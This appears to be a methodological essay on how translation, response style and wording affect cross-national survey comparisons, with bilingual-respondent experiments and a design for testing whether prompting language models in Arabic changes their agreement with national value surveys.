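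Translation remains a problem even if the indexes are formative, as Welzel argues. Weak correlations between items would then be harmless, but a question changed by translation would still not be equivalent to the original, and the change would affect the index. For example, if an index averages 12 equally weighted items and a translation lowers the answers to one of them by one point, the index falls by 1/12 of a point.

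The central disagreement is over external linkage. Meuleman and colleagues object that checking an index against outside facts already assumes that countries' scores are comparable. Whether a bias shows up in such a check depends on how it is distributed. If it is unrelated to both the true scores and the outside fact, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(T / (T + B))

where T is the variance of countries' true averages and B is the variance of the bias. Let the true averages have a standard deviation of 1 and the bias a standard deviation of 0.5, so that T = 1 and B = 0.25. A true correlation of 0.70 then appears as 0.63. Welzel's side is right that an index with considerable bias can still reveal a real pattern across many countries. But the bias in the difference between any two countries has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. Two populations with the same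 values could easily seem far apart, and the high correlation would give no warning.

Bias can also create a correlation between survey answers and external measures. Kurzman recalls that Inglehart and Welzel once found a weak correlation between support for democracy and countries' political institutions, which existed only because of Vietnam's extreme support for army rule. They said they were suspicious of it. If Kurzman is right about the Vietnamese questionnaire, a translation error produced this correlation.

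Sokolov used a simulation to show that this could happen more widely. He started from Welzel and Inglehart's finding that choice and voice correlate at 0.22 among individuals but 0.62 among country averages. He simulated 100,000 people with a similarly weak correlation between two attitudes, divided them into 100 groups, and gave each group related biases on both attitudes. The correlation between the group averages rose to 0.55.

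The simulation shows that shared bias can produce such a pattern, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Sokolov assigned people to groups at random, so the groups hardly differed in their true averages. With 1,000 people per group, those averages had a standard deviation of about 0.03 (1/√1,000), compared with 0.04 for the biases he added. Real countries differ much more, so biases would have to be far larger to have the same effect.

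In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answer their critics with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. They now describe non-invariance as an artefact of differences between group averages on scales with a fixed minimum and maximum. This is a stronger claim than their earlier one, that such differences are a main source of non-invariance. The proof can show that the artefact exists, but not how much of the non-invariance in a given survey comes from it. The argument has since spread to psychology, where *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) describes measurement invariance in its subtitle as "rarely appropriate" for comparative research.

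The two sides partly defend different uses of the data. Researchers testing whether richer countries tend to have more liberal values can tolerate a good deal of bias if it is unrelated to wealth. The case for scalar invariance is much stronger when they compare particular countries, for example to find out whether Jordanians are more conservative than Moroccans, because the same bias could distort the result. Even then, a failed invariance test is only a reason to look for the cause, which may be a translation, a real difference in how opinions are correlated, or answers bunching at the end of a scale.

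Neither approach helps much with a single item. Factor analysis needs several items on the same attitude, and one bad translation hardly changes a correlation with an outside measure across dozens of countries unless the result is as extreme as Vietnam's. Yet researchers usually score a model's agreement with a national sample item by item before averaging. To find out whether one translated question works like the original, they have to compare the wording or ask bilingual people the question in both languages.

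## Bilingual people asked in one language or the other

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,200 people in Estonia who speak both Estonian and Russian, and randomly assigns each person to be interviewed in one of the two languages. Apart from chance differences, the two groups will be alike in age, income, religion and opinions. If answers to a ten-point question average 5.8 in the Estonian interviews and 5.2 in the Russian ones, the interview language shifted the average by about 0.6 points.

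Ordinary World Values Survey data cannot show this, because people mostly answer in the language they normally speak. The gap between two language groups then has two parts:

observed gap = difference between the populations + effect of the language

In Kazakhstan, for example, people who answered in Kazakh also differ from those who answered in Russian in ethnicity and family background. Randomly assigning the language makes these differences zero on average, but some sampling error remains. With 600 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 × √(1/600 + 1/600), or about 0.14. A gap of 0.6 is therefore clearly real, while a gap of 0.2 may be due to chance.

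The second part includes everything that changes with the language, such as the exact wording, the associations of the words and perhaps the interviewer. Such an experiment therefore shows that the language version matters, but not why. The result also applies only to bilinguals, whose answers in Russian may differ from those of monolingual Russian speakers.

### English questionnaires in 24 countries

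*Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, Fischlmayr and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 3,419 university students in 24 countries. Half the students in each country received a questionnaire in English and half received it in their native language, with 18 native languages in all. Asking each student in only one language avoided the risk that students would remember their first answers and repeat them in the second language.

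In most countries, the researchers handed out both versions in the same class. In the others, they gave the two versions to separate classes, which is a weaker form of random assignment. Age and sex differed between the two groups in some countries, so the analysis adjusts for both. It also adjusts for how often students read English.

The questionnaire had 68 items on cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing optional courses. For each item, the researchers measured the differences between countries with an F-value, which without the adjustments is roughly

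F = n × variance of the country averages / variance within countries

where n is the number of students per country. F is about 1 when the countries differ only by chance. The table shows the averages of the published F-values.

| Type of question | Items | Native language | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | 42 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Ideal job | 18 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| Reasons for choosing a course | 8 | 11.9 | 8.1 |

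Students' answers differed less between countries in English on 64 of the 68 items, and the researchers report 58 of these reductions as significant. One of the 58 is probably a misprint, since it is smaller than several they report as non-significant. On the statement that it is best to live for the moment, F fell from 18.0 to 4.6 in English. With about 71 students per country and version, the averages imply that the standard deviation between countries was about a quarter smaller in English.

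Harzing and colleagues attribute the reduction to cultural accommodation, a term from Yang and Bond (1980) for unconsciously adjusting one's answers to the culture associated with the questionnaire's language. If Poles and Mexicans both adjust their answers towards an English-speaking culture, their answers also become more alike.

Translation could produce the same reduction. All the students who answered in English read the same sentences, while the others read one of 18 translations, and any quirk in a translation adds to the differences between countries. The researchers argue that an error in one language would matter little across so many items and countries. That would be true of an overall average, where errors can cancel out, but independent errors tend to increase the variance between countries. If translation shifted each country's average on an item by about a quarter of a point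 on the five-point scale, it would account for the whole reduction. Comparing only countries that used the same translation would remove this problem, but the article doesn't make this comparison.

Differences in how people use the scale are a less likely explanation. In a comparison of 26 countries, people chose the middle of the scale more often in English and the extremes more often in their native language. But if answers shrink towards the middle in the same proportion, the variance between countries and the variance within them fall by the same factor, and F does not change. Careless or confused answers in English could lower F, because they increase the variance within countries.

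### Moving towards British answers

If accommodation is the cause, answers in English should be closer to those of native English speakers. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004) tested this in 14 countries, with British students as the reference group. The analysis combined the items into 13 scores and standardised each student's answers within each subject area, which removes general habits in using the scale.

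Harzing first selected the comparisons in which students who answered in their native language differed significantly from the British. She then checked whether answering in English made a significant difference, and in which direction.

| Type of score | Native-language answers differed from British | English made a difference | English was a move towards the British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | 51 | 25 | 23 |
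| Ideal job | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Reasons for choosing a course | 21 | 5 | 5 |

Chance would produce only a handful of significant effects in 106 comparisons, so the 46 found are good evidence that the language of the questionnaire matters. The direction of the effects is weaker evidence for accommodation, because of how Harzing selected the comparisons. Suppose British and Polish students hold the same view and average 3.0 in English, but the Polish translation raises answers to 3.4. This comparison is included in the analysis because of the 0.4 gap between the Polish-language and British averages, and the gap disappears when the Polish students answer in English. This would look like complete accommodation to British culture, although only the wording had changed. Sampling error has a similar effect, because when a native-language average is too far from the British one by chance, the English-language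 average from the same country will usually be closer.

The course questions can partly separate accommodation from translation effects. They have little to do with national culture, so accommodation should hardly affect them, but translation could. Using English made a difference in 24% of comparisons on the course questions and in nearly half of the others. This somewhat favours accommodation, though a sentence about a convenient timetable is probably also easier to translate than one about hierarchy.

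The British students were younger than most of the others (average age 19, compared with about 22 overall) and were the only native English speakers in the study. Several value scores were also unreliable because their items were only loosely related.

In one of several earlier studies set in Hong Kong, Ralston, Cunniff and Gustafson (1995) compared bilingual Chinese managers who answered a values questionnaire in English with others who answered it in Chinese. Their results supported accommodation. But Harzing and colleagues point out that the managers who answered in English were also closer to American managers in age, years employed, seniority and company size. Ralston and colleagues had measured some of these characteristics but did not include them in the analysis, so the managers' careers may explain part of the difference in their answers. Harzing's 108 Hong Kong students were better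 matched. On four of the 13 scores, those who answered in English differed significantly from those who answered in Chinese, each time in the direction of the British respondents.

### Estonian and Russian

The political scientists Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits used the same design to test the more specific idea that grammar influences political opinions. Estonian speakers can use the present tense for future events, while Russian, as the researchers classify it, requires speakers to distinguish the future from the present. They predicted that the future would seem closer in Estonian, making people more willing to pay now for later benefits.

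*Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies* (Pérez and Tavits, 2017) randomly assigned the interview language of 1,200 bilingual adults in Estonia. Those interviewed in Estonian were more supportive of a green tax on petrol. They were also more likely to say they kept working on uninteresting tasks to get ahead and resisted temptation when there was work to do. Pérez and Tavits interpret these answers as signs of a more future-oriented view of time, but the answers could equally reflect a norm of diligence that people associate with Estonian.

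As a check, the researchers asked about criminalising prostitution, a policy with no obvious connection to time, and found no difference between the languages. This is weak evidence against a general effect on all political answers. If 600 people answered in each language and opinion was evenly divided, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 percentage points, and the researchers would miss a real difference of five points more than half the time.

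The researchers then analyzed data from the World Values Survey. After adjusting for several political and socio-economic characteristics, they found that people who spoke a "futureless" language at home were 8% more likely to support environmental protection and 17% more likely to have saved money in the past year. Random assignment had removed differences between populations, but this comparison includes them again. Finns and Russians differ in much more than the future tense, and a few adjustments cannot account for all of those differences.

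*Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (Pérez and Tavits, 2019) made the same argument about gender. Russian nouns have grammatical gender and Estonian nouns do not, so Pérez and Tavits expected Estonian to elicit more liberal attitudes towards women. An experiment with 1,200 Estonian–Russian bilinguals supported this. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, but only on questions with an obvious connection to gender. There was also some evidence that the effect weakened when the researchers drew attention to social norms about acceptable behaviour.

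Neither experiment separates the effects of grammar from those of culture. If bilinguals associate Estonian with a society that is more liberal about women and more concerned about the environment, that association alone could explain their answers. Answers to questions that do not involve gender or the future would not differ by language if the two societies had similar norms on those topics.

In *Voicing Politics*, a critique of the researchers' 2022 book of the same name, Anderson (2025) accepts that switching languages changes answers but rejects the grammatical explanation. He argues that Estonian and Russian both express the future partly through aspect, the grammatical marking of an action as complete or ongoing. He thinks the answers change because every question relies on unspoken context, which differs between languages and which a questionnaire cannot control.

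Anderson's clearest example concerns the finding in *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (2018) that bilinguals interviewed in a minority language were more likely to identify the anti-minority party in their country. The researchers believe that speaking a minority language makes people think more about ethnic divisions. But Anderson says that every Russian translation of "nationalist" suggests "anti-Russian", so in Estonia the Russian question may simply have given a better clue to the answer.

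### Designs that separate the explanations

Ayres, Kricheli-Katz and Regev (2022), in *Do Languages Generate Future-Oriented Economic Behavior?*, asked bilinguals in 12 language pairs to make economic decisions about the future. People addressed in whichever of their two languages marks the future more distinctly tended to value future events less. The cultural contrast varies from pair to pair, which makes it harder to explain the result by the culture of one country. The study is therefore better evidence for some effect of how languages express time than a study of a single pair would be.

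It still does not show that tense is the cause. *Low-certainty modals not future tenses cause increased psychological discounting* compares English with Dutch and attributes the difference to words such as "may" and "might", which make future outcomes sound less certain. Laboratory experiments by Chen and colleagues (2019) and Angerer and colleagues (2021) varied the tense of the instructions and found no significant effect on patience, though the change in wording may have been too slight to have one.

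Experiments within one language also avoid the problem of translation. Tavits and Pérez (2019), in *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, ran three experiments in Swedish in which only the pronoun differed. According to *Voicing Politics* (2022), a summary of their book from Washington University in St. Louis, people who used gender-neutral pronouns were afterwards less likely to express prejudice against LGBTQ people. These experiments show that a small change in wording can affect opinions. But a gender-neutral pronoun may also remind people of the debate about gender, so even this design does not completely isolate the effect of grammar.

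The other explanations call for different experiments, as the table shows.

| Possible cause | Change that would test it |
|---|---|
| The language calls up the norms of its culture | Remind people of the culture, but keep the language the same |
| People adjust to a presumed audience | Change the interviewer or the stated sponsor, but keep the language the same |
| The translation alters the question | Give half of each language group a second, independent translation |
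| People use the scale differently | Add unrelated questions with the same scale, half of them worded in reverse |

The term "cultural accommodation" covers the first two causes, which are easy to confuse. A Hong Kong manager might think about work differently in English, or might think the same way in both languages but say what an English-speaking researcher seems to expect. A private questionnaire makes the second less likely but does not rule it out, since the respondent can still imagine a reader.

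In all eight countries where Harzing found a full or partial language effect on the individualism score, the score was lower in English. The British students' scores were also lower. These results suggest that people were not acting out a stereotype of English speakers as individualistic.

### Bilingual people and multilingual models

A multilingual model, like a bilingual respondent, can answer both language versions of a survey. Because a researcher can ask the same model every question in both languages, random assignment is not needed to make two groups alike. If each prompt starts a new conversation, the first answer cannot influence the second. Apart from random variation, any difference between the two answers is then an effect of the language version, though this still includes any effects of translation and scale use.

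Comparing one bilingual person's answers in two languages rules out differences between populations as an explanation, but comparing one model's answers does not. A bilingual Estonian has one life history, although she may associate some experiences with Russian and others with Estonian. A model learned the two languages from text by a large number of authors, many of whom knew only one of them. On the population reading, switching the prompt language therefore brings in a different population's opinions. Experiments with bilinguals can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

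A bilingual person may accommodate an interviewer to win approval or avoid giving offence. A model has no such social relationship with a reader, but its answers could still look like accommodation, because the prompt language gives it information about who is probably asking and developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies.

Harzing and colleagues' main finding has a rough counterpart in models. When prompts named the country, the answers of the ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* also differed less between countries in English than in the survey languages. Yet the English answers correlated better with the real differences between countries. Harzing and colleagues recommend translated questionnaires because English ones may hide national differences, but they measured only the size of those differences and had no outside standard for their accuracy. The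 case for translation may still be stronger for students, because a Polish student brings Polish experience to an English questionnaire, while a model answering as a Pole in English has only what it learned from text.

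## Whether a model's scores in two languages can be compared

Translation can shift the answers of a national sample, and it can also shift those of a model that reads the same translation. An alignment score mixes both shifts with any real difference in opinion. For a single question, with the English master version as the reference point, the parts are

sample's average = people's views + effect of the translation on people + people's response style + noise

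model's average = views the model represents + effect of the translation on the model + the model's response style + noise

"Views" here means the average answer that the English question would get if nothing else interfered. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

gap = difference in views + (effect of the translation on the model − effect on people) + difference in response style + noise

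When the prompt is in English, the model isn't given the translation, so the translation's wording doesn't affect its answers. The wording still affects the human respondents' answers, because they answered the translated question. When the prompt uses the official translation, the effects on the model and on the respondents cancel out only if the wording affects both in the same way.

### A gain from matching the wording

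Translation can affect a score by changing the question. In Arabic, the question about casual sex becomes a wider one about sex outside marriage. Arabic-speaking respondents and a model prompted in Arabic both answer this wider question, while a model prompted in English answers the original one.

This example uses Lebanon rather than Egypt because Egypt's team left out several of the survey's questions on sexual behaviour. IHSN lists the casual-sex question for Lebanon, with 1,200 answers on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Suppose Lebanese respondents would have averaged 4 on the English question, and the model's views correspond to a 6 in either language. The table shows what happens if the Arabic wording moves every answer by one point.

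| Effect of the Arabic wording | Sample | Model, English prompt | Model, Arabic prompt | Gap, English | Gap, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers answers by 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Raises answers by 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, switching to Arabic brings the model a point closer to the sample, although its views have not changed. In the second row, the same switch takes it a point further away. So matching the wording brings the model closer to the sample only if the translation had moved respondents away from the model's English answer.

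The gap in Arabic is 2 in both rows, which is the true difference in views. To find out how far a model is from Lebanese opinion, a researcher should therefore use the wording that Lebanese people heard. But a closer match in Arabic doesn't show that the language led the model to express Arab views.

This explanation of matched-language gains is an inference, because none of the World Values Survey comparisons described so far isolates the effect. It could apply to the gains that Liu and colleagues and Jian and colleagues found with official translations, but not to GPT-3.5's gain on Egypt, because AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote their own Arabic questions. Similarly, Kazemi and colleagues object to machine-translated questions because a mismatch in wording can exaggerate a model's error.

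The argument matters only if many questions changed meaning in translation, which is hard to judge. The native speakers who helped Kazemi and colleagues also thought that the Swahili word "imani" does not fully convey religion, and that the Russian term for a housewife means something like "an owner who is at home". But the Russian phrase they quote is also an ordinary term for a housewife. The Mandarin version omits "for a man" from the question about a man beating his wife, which probably changes little.

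A researcher could test the inference by translating the Arabic question back into English and putting that version to the model as well. The gain then splits into two parts:

gain from wording = gap with the original English − gap with the back-translation

gain from language = gap with the back-translation − gap with the official Arabic

In the first row of the example, the back-translation would lower the model's English answer from 6 to 5. The gain from wording would then be 3 − 2 = 1, and the gain from language would be 2 − 2 = 0. If Arabic also made the model's views more conservative, its Arabic answer would fall below 5, and the gain from language would be positive.

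English readers may take "sex outside marriage" to mean adultery, so "sex between people who are not married to each other" would be a back-translation closer to the wider meaning. A new Arabic translation of "casual sex" would provide a second check, since it would change the language but keep the original meaning.

### One model is not a sample of people

Survey researchers normally look for translation effects by testing for measurement invariance, but these tests are a poor fit for models. Factor analysis estimates loadings from differences between people. For example, people with more permissive views tend to rate divorce, abortion and casual sex higher than others do, and the analysis measures how closely these ratings correlate. A model at temperature 0 gives only one set of answers, so there are no differences to analyse.

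Asking a model the same questions repeatedly hardly helps. When Asseri and Asseri sent each prompt to JEV 30 times, its answers had an average standard deviation of only 0.03 on a five-point scale. Even thousands of runs could not reveal an attitude shared across questions if each question starts a new conversation, because a random rise in the answer on divorce then has no connection with the answer on abortion.

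Researchers can create variation by having a model imitate many people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) did this and tested whether a questionnaire worked the same way for simulated men and women. The comparative fit index was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level and 0.932 at the scalar level. The final drop of 0.021 is about twice the usual limit, and the paper reports only limited support for scalar invariance.

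The same test could compare personas who answer in Arabic with personas who answer in English. It would show whether the personas' answers to different questions are related in the same way in both languages, but not whether Lebanese people's answers are related in that way.

A researcher can also treat many models as a sample, in which case the loadings describe how models differ. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains how to compare these loadings with human ones. If the two sets differ, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, assuming models have it at all.

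Existing results are discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of three models whose answers to a personality questionnaire fitted the human factor structure very badly. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently people answer related items, still looked acceptable. The paper also cites differences of 5–20% between a model's scores on translated versions of the same item.

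### Response bias in 56 models

A high alpha can hide a bad fit because a model that favours one end of the scale appears consistent if all the items run in the same direction. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from such response biases. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the answers with those of large human samples.

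Their method depends on pairs of opposites. Agreement with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, and agreement with "I keep my cool" indicates less. Researchers call the first kind of item forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed. An anxious person gives a high answer to the first and a low answer to the second, while someone who just likes high numbers gives high answers to both. In the model that Meyer and colleagues use,

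average on forward items = trait + bias

average on reverse items = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

and therefore

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − midpoint

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Bias accounts for (1 + correlation) / 2 of the variance.

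On the five main personality scales, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 for 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Bias therefore accounted for 9–16% of the variance among people and 81–90% among models. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree.

Across all 29 scales and tasks, the models looked consistent only where most items were keyed in the same direction. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items and close to zero on balanced scales. In people, the balance of a scale mattered much less.

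These percentages describe differences between models, so they are limited evidence about any single model. If all 56 models had the same definite personality, the trait would not vary and bias would account for nearly all the variance. However, the models' trait estimates were also near the middle of the scale on all five dimensions, which suggests that their answers contained little personality. The ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, were less biased than the openly available ones but still generally more biased than the average person.

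Meyer and colleagues' formulas show how a bias that differs between languages could be mistaken for a change of opinion, although the researchers did not study values or vary the prompt language. The next table uses invented answers on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3.

| Prompt language | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
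| Arabic | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

A researcher who had only the forward items would conclude that Arabic had raised the trait by 0.4. Researchers who use the World Values Survey are often in this position, because its questions on what is justifiable all run in the same direction, and agreement is the traditional answer to every question on whether men should come first. A model that prefers lower numbers in Arabic than in English would look more conservative in Arabic on the questions about what is justifiable, whatever its views.

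### Rankings that change with the language

Even if absolute scores are not comparable, models might rank in the same order in every language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) tested this in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using the Political Compass rather than the World Values Survey. The Political Compass has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to five models, four times each, and did not compare the answers with a human sample.

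Five models form ten pairs. Between English and Spanish, four pairs changed order on each axis. Between English and French, four changed order on the economic axis and five on the social axis. If the rankings in two languages were unrelated, five pairs would change order on average, so the English ranking was almost no help in predicting the Spanish and French rankings.

Some of these reversals mean little because the models' scores were so close. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large differed by only 0.064 on the social axis in English. Other reversals reflect a real change in a model's score. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which was the most right-wing of the five models in English, at −4.87, and the most left-wing in Spanish, at −6.59.

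To see whether the official translations were responsible, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. They also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back with DeepL. The table shows how much further to the right each model's economic position was in Spanish than in English.

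| Model | Official versions | New Spanish translation | Both versions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

The results were broadly similar with the new translations. With the official versions, 13 of the 30 differences between languages stayed on the same side of zero when the researchers resampled the questions. Twelve of those 13 had the same sign and passed the same test with the new translations. Shifts under the two sets of translations correlated at 0.94 or more, but a high correlation is easy to get with five models when one shifts much further than the rest.

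Rewording had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's move to the right in Spanish disappeared, and three models that had hardly moved now shifted to the left. This is likely because rewording the English statements changed the baseline, moving four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. GPT-3.5's much larger move to the right in French shrank from 4.8 to 2.6 points. A different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, also produced differences between languages, but not always for the same models or in the same direction.

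The study also bears on the wording-match argument. Before looking at any answers, the researchers checked the Spanish version and found ten statements whose meaning had changed. These make up 16% of the questionnaire and contributed little more than that share of the total Spanish–English shift, 17% on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Faulty translation was therefore not the main cause of the shifts. It may matter more in a comparison with a national sample, where the same fault affects respondents' answers.

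### Evidence that opinions carry over

Other researchers have found much smaller differences between languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used 239 statements from websites that match voters with parties. They began with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. They found no significant differences between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish in overall left–right position, and only a few on particular issues. For example, the models favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

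Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or five sets that happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues tried to tell these apart by training two small models on English party manifestos alone to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions. The answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. If the sets were separate, only the English answers should have moved.

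GPT-3.5 showed the largest shifts in one study and few in the other, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict. Differences in how the studies handled wording may explain more. Weeber and colleagues averaged each opinion over many phrasings, which cancels out some of the effects of particular wordings, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues used one phrasing at a time. Weeber and colleagues also screened out the least stable models, which were probably the most likely to change their answers with the language. Some of their issues had as few as 16 statements, too few to detect a modest difference.

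If opinions carry over between languages, a model would represent nearly the same views in English and Spanish. Any shift in its answers would then have to come from how it interprets the translation, its response style or noise. That supports the measurement reading for large Western European languages. The result may not extend to Arabic or Chinese, which Weeber and colleagues did not test and which they think could behave differently.

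Rankings do not always change with the prompt language. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models scenarios in English and Russian, each with two defensible choices. They report that the models kept much the same order across languages, topics, roles and temperatures, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable order is enough for someone who only wants to know which model is the most traditional. But agreement with a national sample depends on where the answers fall on the scale, so a shift of that size could change an alignment score a great deal without changing the order of the models.

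### Noise within one language

A shift between languages means little if a model's answers move just as far within one language. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, studied this with twelve models and ten questions that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study. All the prompts were in English. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation across ten random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random choices) and across 30 versions of the instructions. They compared both with the differences between models:

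noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across instructions) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the combined noise in one model's answer is greater than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be assessed. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a widely used map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries on that map. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 units.

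The ratio depends on which models are compared, because adding an unusual one increases the spread between models and makes all the others look more reliable. For GPT-4o, the ratio probably counts some noise twice, because the researchers ran the model at its default temperature throughout, so the spread across instructions also includes random variation. A low ratio for a question can also hide an unstable model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to the question on homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative versions of the instructions, but the typical ratio for that question was only 0.57 because several other models always answered 10.

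Anyone comparing languages should check whether the shift between them exceeds the spread across wordings. The Political Compass results allow a rough version of this check. Rewording the English questionnaire moved some models by up to 2.5 points, further than any model moved between the official English and Spanish versions. Yet 12 of the 13 language shifts that survived the resampling of questions were more than twice their standard deviation across repeated runs. Repeated runs alone therefore give too much confidence in a language effect.

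### A design for comparing two languages

These results suggest a way to test whether prompting a model in Arabic brings its answers closer to Arab opinion in particular. The same test would work for other languages.

1. Choose questions that every country in the study asked, and include comparison countries where few people speak Arabic. Clean the survey data before averaging. In the Tunisian file that IHSN documents, for instance, the casual-sex variable runs from −5 to 10, because the survey uses negative numbers as codes for missing answers.

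2. Ask at least two bilingual people to compare each official Arabic question with the English and mark changes of meaning. They should work independently and finish before anyone sees the models' answers.

3. Prepare four versions of each question: the original English, the official Arabic, an English back-translation of the official Arabic, and a new Arabic translation that stays close to the English. Add two or three rewordings of each, but always keep the official wording. Nguyen and Ahmad at one point asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, to avoid refusals, and this made it the least reliable of their ten questions.

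4. Add reversed statements to measure response bias in each language. For the question on working mothers, one could be "Children do just as well when their mother works for pay." No national sample has answered these statements, so they can serve only to estimate the bias. Questions that end in "don't you agree?" are unsuitable because, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the meaning of "yes" is then unclear.

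5. Change the language of the questions separately from that of the instructions. Asseri and Asseri linked the smaller difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas in Arabic mainly to the language of the questions. Run the whole comparison with and without a country instruction, and obtain the model's response distribution in the same way throughout.

6. Start a new conversation for every question, and reverse the order of the answer options in half of the prompts. Spend most of the budget on different wordings and orders, with only a few repeats of each. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

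7. Record every refusal, and calculate the scores from questions that the model answered in all four versions.

8. Score each version against every country, and subtract the average gain for the comparison countries from the gain for the Arab ones. Do this question by question, average over wordings and repeats, and only then calculate the uncertainty.

The order of operations in the last step greatly affects the standard error. Forty questions with three wordings and five repeats give 600 answers in each language, but at most 40 independent observations. If the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.10/√40, or 0.016. Treating all 600 answers as independent would give 0.10/√600, or 0.004, and a gain of 0.01 would look significant even though it is smaller than the correct standard error.

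Different explanations of a gain predict different results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The back-translation raises agreement as much as the official Arabic, and the close Arabic translation does not | Matching of altered wording |
| Both Arabic versions raise agreement with Arab samples only, and the back-translation does not | Views that the model associates with Arabic |
| Original and reversed statements both get higher numbers in Arabic | Response style |
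| Arabic raises agreement with every national sample | A general change, such as flatter answers |
| The gain appears with some wordings and not with others | Sensitivity to wording |

A real study would probably find that wording matters for a few questions and response style for others. The questions that the bilingual reviewers marked should help separate the two effects, because matching altered wording can explain gains only on those questions.

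Experiments on a model can't measure how the official translation affected people, so that term in the decomposition needs new interviews. A survey team could randomly assign half of an Arabic-speaking sample to the official question and half to the close translation. If the official wording lowered people's answers by one point and the model's by three, the two effects would not cancel, and the model's stronger response to the wording could bring its answers closer to the sample's.
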